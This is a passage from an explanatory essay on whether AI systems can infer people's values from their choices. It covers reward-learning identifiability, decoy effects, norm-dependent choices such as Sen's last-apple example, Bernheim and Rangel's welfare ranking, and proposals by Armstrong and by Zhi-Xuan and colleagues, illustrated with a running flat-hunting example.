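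To exclude such cases, they assume strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, always curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if an increase in a parameter has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones. In the flats example, the third flat led the observer to a w of 0.66 instead of 0.56. For repeated choices between A and C, c is about 1.1 and D is about 0.03, so the formula limits the error to about 0.23. The actual error of 0.1 is well within the limit, but it is still enough to make the observer recommend A instead of C.

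Hong and colleagues also show that an error in the discount factor increases D at most proportionally, which limits the error in the reward. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's because the two papers start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single set of reward parameters, and each of their experiments had only one unknown number. In one, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft and tended to misjudge gravity, and the unknown number was the position of the landing pad. A formula with one unknown number cannot also include thousands of hidden points at a café.

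Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and object that two reward functions with similar numbers can lead to very different behaviour. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. It fails in one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a simple navigation task. Hong and colleagues' guarantee is therefore useful when utility really is a weighted sum of a few known attributes, but much less useful when the reward model is a neural network, because many different settings of the network may fit the data equally well.

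### Assuming that people mostly choose well

The most common reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people usually do roughly what is good for them, which rules out the minimiser and the indifferent agent. This reply relies on the assumption that the best option is the most likely choice, which is reasonable when one option is much better than the rest.

The logit model works badly when people make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed the logit model. Assuming the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The observer who assumes the logit model concludes that the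 small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

An observer can check the assumption by giving people problems with a known best answer and seeing whether they usually find it. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, varied how much better one option was than another. The decoy effect disappeared when the difference in expected value was large, but persisted when the choice had some consequence for the person. Results like this support the assumption only for large differences, so an observer can learn that someone prefers C to a damp cellar, but not whether w is 0.56 or 0.66.

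### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If the observer knows what a person is trying to achieve, any systematic departure from that goal must come from the planner. So the observer could learn the planner from tasks with known goals, then use it to infer unknown ones. In the flat-hunting example, the observer could offer people a prize for picking the best flat for a client whose w is 0.56. The right answer is A, whether the options are A and B or A, B and D. If adding D makes people pick B more often, the extra choices are errors, and the observer can use their number to work out how large a bonus to subtract when the same people choose for themselves.

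Rohin Shah and colleagues studied methods of this kind in 2019. Skalse and Abate write that Shah's team learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases is hard without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another version, which starts from a planner close to the logit model and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. This version assumes that people are not too far from rational, instead of requiring that some of their goals be known.

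When the observer knows the goals in some tasks, the method depends on the planner being the same in the others. The observer can test part of this by learning people's errors from one set of known goals and predicting their errors on another. If the errors carry over from flats to cars, and from clients who want space to clients who want quiet, they may well carry over to people's own choices. But no such test can include a task where the goal is unknown. People may take more care over their own home than over a client's, or D may give them a reason to choose B that they wouldn't apply on someone else's behalf. The observer also has to assume that people understood and adopted the goal they were given, and many participants in the driving game did not.

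Planners can also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes assume that their behaviour follows a fixed rule. The paper instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning, and makes weaker assumptions about how they learn than previous work on the problem. If errors fade with practice while values stay the same, practice could help an observer tell the two apart, but values may also change with experience.

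### Building in a psychological model

An observer can take the planner from psychology instead of learning it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This observer could explain the unused gym membership as a failed plan to get fit, but the explanation depends on the right bias being on the list. The observer could test this explanation by offering a membership with a fine for every missed session. Someone who sincerely plans to exercise should accept, while someone who just likes having a membership should refuse.

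Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, go further and argue that decoy effects don't have to be mistakes. In their model, a person can only roughly estimate each option's value, and sometimes misjudges which options are better on which attributes. The person then picks the option with the highest expected value given both the estimates and the comparisons. A decoy matters because it adds information about how the other options compare.

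In a simplified version, the flat-hunter gives space and cheapness equal weight, knows only how the flats rank on each attribute, and expects scores to be spread evenly from 0 to 10. With two flats, the better one on an attribute scores 6.7 on average and the worse one 3.3. With three, the averages are 7.5, 5 and 2.5.

| Flats available | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
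| A, B | (6.7 + 3.3)/2 = 5 | (3.3 + 6.7)/2 = 5 |
| A, B, D | (7.5 + 2.5)/2 = 5 | (5 + 7.5)/2 = 6.25 |

D is smaller and more expensive than B, which suggests that B is not especially small. Choosing B is therefore sensible, even though the flat-hunter's weights haven't changed. An adviser who can read the exact scores should ignore D, because the adviser learns nothing new from it.

Howes and colleagues report that people using both kinds of information would get a higher expected value than people using rough estimates alone. Their model correctly predicted reversals in three conditions of an earlier experiment with gambles, and no reversals in a condition where people showed none. It also predicts what happens when people can see a better option that is unavailable, but experiments on this have given conflicting results. The crucial assumption is that people expect options to come from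 some ordinary range. A property agent who picks D to sell B violates this assumption, and can then use the flat-hunter's sensible inference to manipulate them.

Another test is to repeat the choice with and without the decoy. According to *Learning What to Want*, if people have a stable preference that extra options gradually reveal to them, a decoy should stop affecting their choices once they have seen it. If value itself depends on context, they should switch back whenever the decoy is removed and switch again when it returns. The paper cites evidence that context effects do recur, which counts against gradual discovery, but not against Howes and colleagues' model if people judge the options afresh each time.

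In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues adapted Howes and colleagues' model to infer unknown utilities. Exact calculation is too slow, so they trained one neural network to approximate the expected utilities and another to predict choices. They compared their model with the ordinary logit model and with the linear context logit, which adjusts each attribute's weight according to the average attributes of the choice set. They also tested a combination of their model and the linear context logit. The table shows each model's total loss on four sets of human choices, where lower is better.

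| Choices | Ordinary logit | Linear context logit | Psychological model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, three at a time | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, in pairs | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, six at a time | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties, three at a time | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

On all four, the psychological model describes people's choices better than ordinary logit, the model that most reward learning uses. But a better fit doesn't show that the model has separated values from errors. The linear context logit fits about as well, and an observer can read its changing weights either as biases or as real changes in what people want. De Peuter and colleagues choose the first reading by treating preferences as a fixed utility function, separate from people's choices. This is the kind of normative assumption that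 Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs.

A stronger check would compare the inferred utilities with a measure that doesn't come from the same choices. The rental data make this partly possible, because participants had already stated what they thought each property was worth. But using those valuations as the standard assumes that they are closer to the person's values than the choices are, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets show that stated prices are biased too.

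## Deciding which context-dependent choices express values

A choice can depend on the other options without being a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing. With two apples in the basket, the guest would have taken one. No fixed ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, yet the guest isn't confused. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

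*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples. Someone would visit a distant acquaintance for tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine is evidence about what kind of house it is. The flat-hunter's choices followed the same pattern when D, a flat worse than B in both respects, came on the market.

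| Choice between two options | Third option | Choice among all three | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing over an apple | A second apple | An apple | Taking an apple is no longer rude |
| Tea over staying at home | Cocaine | Staying at home | The visitor has learned something about the host |
| Flat A over flat B | Flat D | Flat B | B looks better beside D |

An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these cases apart, but an adviser should treat them differently. The guest cares about manners, and the visitor has the same values as before but new information. The flat-hunter may have fallen for the property agent's trick.

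### Redescribing the options

The usual way to make the guest's choices consistent is to describe the options in more detail, as with the woman who drank tea before important meetings. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become separate options. The guest prefers taking one of two apples to taking none, and prefers taking none to taking the last apple.

The trouble is that the same method works for any choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe the general version, which labels every option with the choice set it came from. No labelled option appears twice, so the inequalities never conflict, but they also don't help predict the next choice.

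Bossert and Suzumura add the norm to the model instead of relabelling the options. The observer lists which options a norm forbids in which choice sets, and assumes that the person picks the best of the remaining options. Leaving the last apple then produces no inequality, because the norm forbids taking it, while taking one of two apples shows that the guest likes apples at least as much as nothing. This works well if the observer knows the norm from some other source. But Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, so an observer could also invent a norm against taking A whenever D is available. If the observer may do this for every awkward choice, the method excludes no more than relabelling does.

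In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains this rule using Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. If it is rational to care about cowardice, "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" are different outcomes, and Maurice's preferences are consistent.

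Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Broome's rule can exclude "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" as a separate outcome, since the availability of Volkswagen shares doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn.

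The rule is harder to apply when the reason is less clear-cut. Suppose Maurice refuses to stay at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for not having gone. Filipović argues that we can't decide whether this feeling makes the outcomes different without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which is what the rule was meant to tell us.

Other philosophers have tried to leave the decision to the chooser. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory already assumes a description containing everything the person considers relevant. James Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine staying at home without the cowardice, and check that he would then prefer it to mountaineering. Filipović objects that Herb would pass both tests, because he cares which shares are next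 to each other and can give suitable answers about imaginary cases. So a rule based only on what the person cares about permits almost anything, and a stricter rule needs a judgement about what is worth caring about. That judgement is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said observers can't learn from behaviour alone.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that people who care about what would have happened otherwise can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the description of each outcome includes what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that 6/7 of defendants would avoid a new arrest before trial if the judge demanded cash bail, and 5/6 would if the judge released them without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of defendants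 and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives the arrests that bail prevents half the weight of those it causes will release people, even though this leads to more arrests. Many people would find that reasonable. But in a game of Russian roulette, someone using the same weights would prefer a 1 in 6 chance of death to a 1 in 7 chance. The axioms permit both preferences, so we need some other reason to accept the first and reject the second.

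### Looking for the person's reasons

Dietrich and List try to explain choices by the properties of options that motivate a person, instead of by a ranking of whole options. In their model, a person notices some properties of each option in a given context and picks the option with the best combination of them. A property can belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit, or depend on what else is available, such as being the last apple in the basket.

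Suppose a basket holds two small apples and one big banana. Pauline politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, so she takes an apple, though she would otherwise prefer a bigger fruit. William, who is polite but weak-willed, also takes an apple. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes William forget his manners and take the banana, while Pauline still takes an apple.

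Pauline always cares about size and politeness, and the basket affects only which choices are polite. William cares about different things depending on whether there is chocolate. Dietrich and List suggest that changes in what a person cares about, like William's, often explain framing effects and other limits on rationality. They suggest that a stable concern for something that depends on context, like Pauline's, often explains sophisticated behaviour such as following norms. This suggests a rule of thumb of including Pauline's kind of context-dependence in the utility function and being suspicious of William's.

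The rule is difficult to apply because the same choices can fit both kinds. Suppose a flat-hunter always picks the flat closest to some ideal, and the ideal rent moves with the average rent on the market. This person may have one stable concern, paying close to the average rent. Or they may want to pay close to 700 euros in one market and close to 900 in another. Dietrich and List point out that the behaviour looks sophisticated under the first explanation and irrational under the second.

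They suggest preferring explanations that use few properties, and ignoring properties that don't affect what the person does. They also recommend using evidence other than choices, such as the person's answers to questions. People may be better at reporting what they cared about than what made them care about it. The flat-hunter might correctly say that rent mattered more this time without realising that D was the cause.

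The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what determines which property of an option motivated a choice. If a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones, a customer's preference for coffee fits the theory that they care only about red cups. An observer can test this by swapping the cups. But if coffee and red cups always came together, like the balconies and high floors, the observer would have to rely on knowing that people seldom choose drinks by the colour of the cup.

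### Keeping only what the choices agree on

Some economists try to avoid deciding what moved the person. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where choices conflict, the two options stay unranked. Applied to the flat-hunter's four choices, the rule gives these results:

| Flats | What the flat-hunter did | Result |
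|---|---|---|
| C and A | Took C the only time both were available | C above A |
| A and B | Took A when D was absent and B when D was present | Unranked |
| B and D | Never took D | B above D |
| A and D | Took B the only time both were available | A above D |
| B and C | Never saw both together | No evidence |

An adviser who follows this rule can tell the flat-hunter to take C instead of A, but has no grounds for recommending either A or B over the other. The rule also ranks A above D, although the flat-hunter has never chosen A when D was available.

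Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking never contains a loop, however erratic the choices are. Suppose x ranks above y, y above z, and z above x. When all three are available, the person can't choose any of them, because each ranks below another. But the person has to choose something, so the loop is impossible.

The proof requires choices from every finite choice set, which the observer of the flat-hunter doesn't have. Read literally, the rule would rank B above C and C above B, because the flat-hunter has never chosen either one when both were available. Or suppose someone picks soup over salad, salad over a sandwich, and a sandwich over soup. From those three choices alone, the rule ranks the dishes in a loop. If the person also picks soup when all three are available, soup and the sandwich become unranked and the loop disappears. An observer with a short record therefore has to ask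 more questions or use a model to predict the missing choices.

The rule never ranks an option above the one the person chose from a set containing both. Bernheim and Rangel show that any other rule with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked. Respecting every choice can mean recognising several best options. For example, someone might buy strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but buy nothing when offered thirty flavours. Strawberry jam and buying nothing then both count as best in the larger set, because the person chose each when the other was available.

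The rule leaves more comparisons unranked when context effects are stronger. Suppose other flats can shift the difference in utility between A and B by at most half a point. A's utility exceeds B's by 11w − 6 points, so the two flats are unranked only if w is between 0.5 and 0.591. If the largest possible shift is 0.1 points, that range narrows to between 0.536 and 0.555. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that the ranking approaches the one given by an ordinary utility function as the anomalies shrink. An observer who ignores small context effects will therefore be only slightly wrong about what is better for the person.

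The word "never" is a problem if people make random mistakes. If a flat-hunter misclicks and takes A over C once in a hundred times, the rule can't rank those two flats either. Under the logit model, every option has some chance of being chosen, so with enough data the rule would rank nothing. The observer has to remove the mistakes before applying the rule.

### Which choices should count?

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood what the options were. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right, and the observer shouldn't infer that they want to be hit. Evidence about what people noticed or understood can come from psychology, brain scans or a simple test of their knowledge. The observer uses this evidence only to decide which choices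 to count, never as a substitute for choices. The flat-hunter saw all three flats and could read their scores, so the choice of B would normally count under this test.

We could ask the flat-hunter which of the two choices should count, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that such an answer is just another choice made in a particular context. Suppose someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, but orders it when Tuesday comes. If we ask on Monday which decision should count, they will probably say the plan to skip dessert. They may answer differently on Tuesday, and asking which answer should count raises the same problem again.

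They also propose testing whether a circumstance is part of an option by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour is part of the option. But a number that influenced the chooser, such as the last digits of a social security number, may have no effect on whoever decides instead. By this test, much of what is wrong with taking the last apple belongs to the act of taking it. A guest who would never take it might be delighted if the host handed it over, so the host shouldn't infer from the guest's restraint that the guest doesn't want an apple.

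Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant proposed a rule that uses only choices between two options. According to Bernheim and Rangel, it ranks x above y if the person picks x from that pair under all circumstances, such as different wordings or orders. This rule ranks A above B, because the flat-hunter took B only when D was present. That ranking is right if D is a trick. But the rule also ranks taking nothing above taking an apple, because the guest declines the apple when those are the only options. In the fruit basket example, the larger choice set gives better evidence of what the guest likes to eat.

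Rubinstein and Salant have also studied what an observer can infer by assuming that a particular mental process distorts a fixed ranking. Suppose the observer knows that a flat-hunter views flats one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If the flat-hunter takes A when A comes first and B when B comes first, both flats are good enough, and the choices don't show which is better. If they pass over A and then take B, B must be better. The observer can attribute the apparent contradiction in the first case to the order of viewing only because they already know how the person chooses.

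In a 2007 model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, a person uses one criterion to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. The model fits the flat-hunter's choices between A and B only if D knocks A off the shortlist and B then beats D. It therefore predicts that the flat-hunter would choose D if only A and D were available. This seems unlikely, since A is worth at least a point more than D for any w that fits the flat-hunter's first two choices. Asking the flat-hunter to choose between A and D could therefore refute the model. Even if the model were correct, an adviser would still have to decide whether the shortlisting criterion was something the person valued or just a shortcut.

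### Giving more weight to reflection

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them and give their considered answers more weight than their quick choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that matter to them for more than practical reasons. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be both open for business and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something you value.

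In one method, a chatbot interviews people about what an AI system should consider when answering a particular question, and summarises each person's answer on a "values card". Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation. Because each judgement applies to a stated situation, someone can put honesty first in one and kindness first in another without contradicting themselves.

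Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final result was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. These results show that people accept the process, but not that it found values they already held, since an interview is also a context and a chatbot's questions can influence the answers.

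### Is there a preference underneath?

An adviser who subtracts D's effect to find out what the flat-hunter "really" wants assumes that there is an answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. It treats departures from standard theory as mistakes, and is meant to reconstruct the preferences that people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They object that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent thinks.

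Someone choosing between the flats could know every score, make no error of logic, and still like B more than A when D is on the list, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily restore the preference for A. An adviser can't find a context-free preference by removing D either, because A and B are still part of each other's context. If people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no settled ranking of A and B to recover.

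The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the criticisms made by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, including their claims that there is little evidence about purified preferences and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we think of rationality as a fit between a person's attitudes instead of a way of reasoning. A purified preference is then one the person would have if their attitudes fitted together.

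This defence answers the complaint about psychology, but an adviser can't use it to decide which preference to choose. The flat-hunter could become consistent by always preferring A to B or always preferring B to A. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the objection altogether by treating choices as guidance in their own right rather than as evidence of hidden preferences, but their approach can't rank A and B.

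### Proposals for AI

AI researchers have drawn two different lessons from these problems. Stuart Armstrong helped show that researchers can't separate a person's rewards from their planning by looking at choices alone. He accepts that human preferences are contradictory and incomplete, but still wants to combine them into a single utility function. He starts with the judgements people make in their own thoughts, such as that one outcome is better than another or that some action was a mistake. He counts only judgements made in reasonable situations, because drugs or brain surgery could make people endorse almost anything.

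Under this proposal, the guest's thought that taking the last apple would be rude counts as a preference. If the flat-hunter later thinks "that agent tricked me", that thought counts against choosing B. When preferences conflict, Armstrong weights each according to how strongly the person holds it. People's preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they cared less about status, can change those weights and even the method of combining them.

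Armstrong would add up some preferences and combine others with a smooth version of the minimum, so that no important preference ends up with almost nothing. If one future scores 10 for wealth and 0 for generosity, and another scores 4 for each, adding favours the first future and taking the minimum favours the second. Armstrong says some of these decisions are arbitrary and that he is aiming for an adequate result, since he doubts that a single best one exists. The researcher Wei Dai objected that many people have terrible preferences about their preferences, and that the result could also be terrible if there are moral truths the method misses. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences.

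Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a single utility function as the target. They argue that preferences change with time and context, that people build them from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common scale. A utility function records that someone left the last apple, but not that they did so to be polite, so an AI system can't use it to work out what politeness would require elsewhere.

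One proposal is that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms, and different systems could follow different ones. Such norms would settle some questions that people's choices can't. For example, we don't need to know whether the flat-hunter truly prefers A or B to agree that a housing adviser shouldn't add D to the list to make B look better.

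But norms can't replace preferences entirely. A housing adviser who follows every professional standard still needs to know whether a client cares more about space or rent, and the client's choices are good evidence of that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and choosing a flat is often such a task. Bernheim and Rangel's result about small anomalies supports using choices here, since a decoy effect of half a point can't mislead an adviser about flats that differ by three points.

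A defender of preference-based methods can also point out that people agree on norms by making judgements, which depend on wording and context just as their choices do. A record of people's choices also gives them some protection against an adviser or company that claims to know their values better than they do. This is a strong reason to keep collecting choices, but a weak reason to let them decide everything. When a chatbot answers a question about abortion, for example, there may be no agreed way to trade off the values involved, and a user's preference for one answer doesn't show that it meets the standards of a good adviser.
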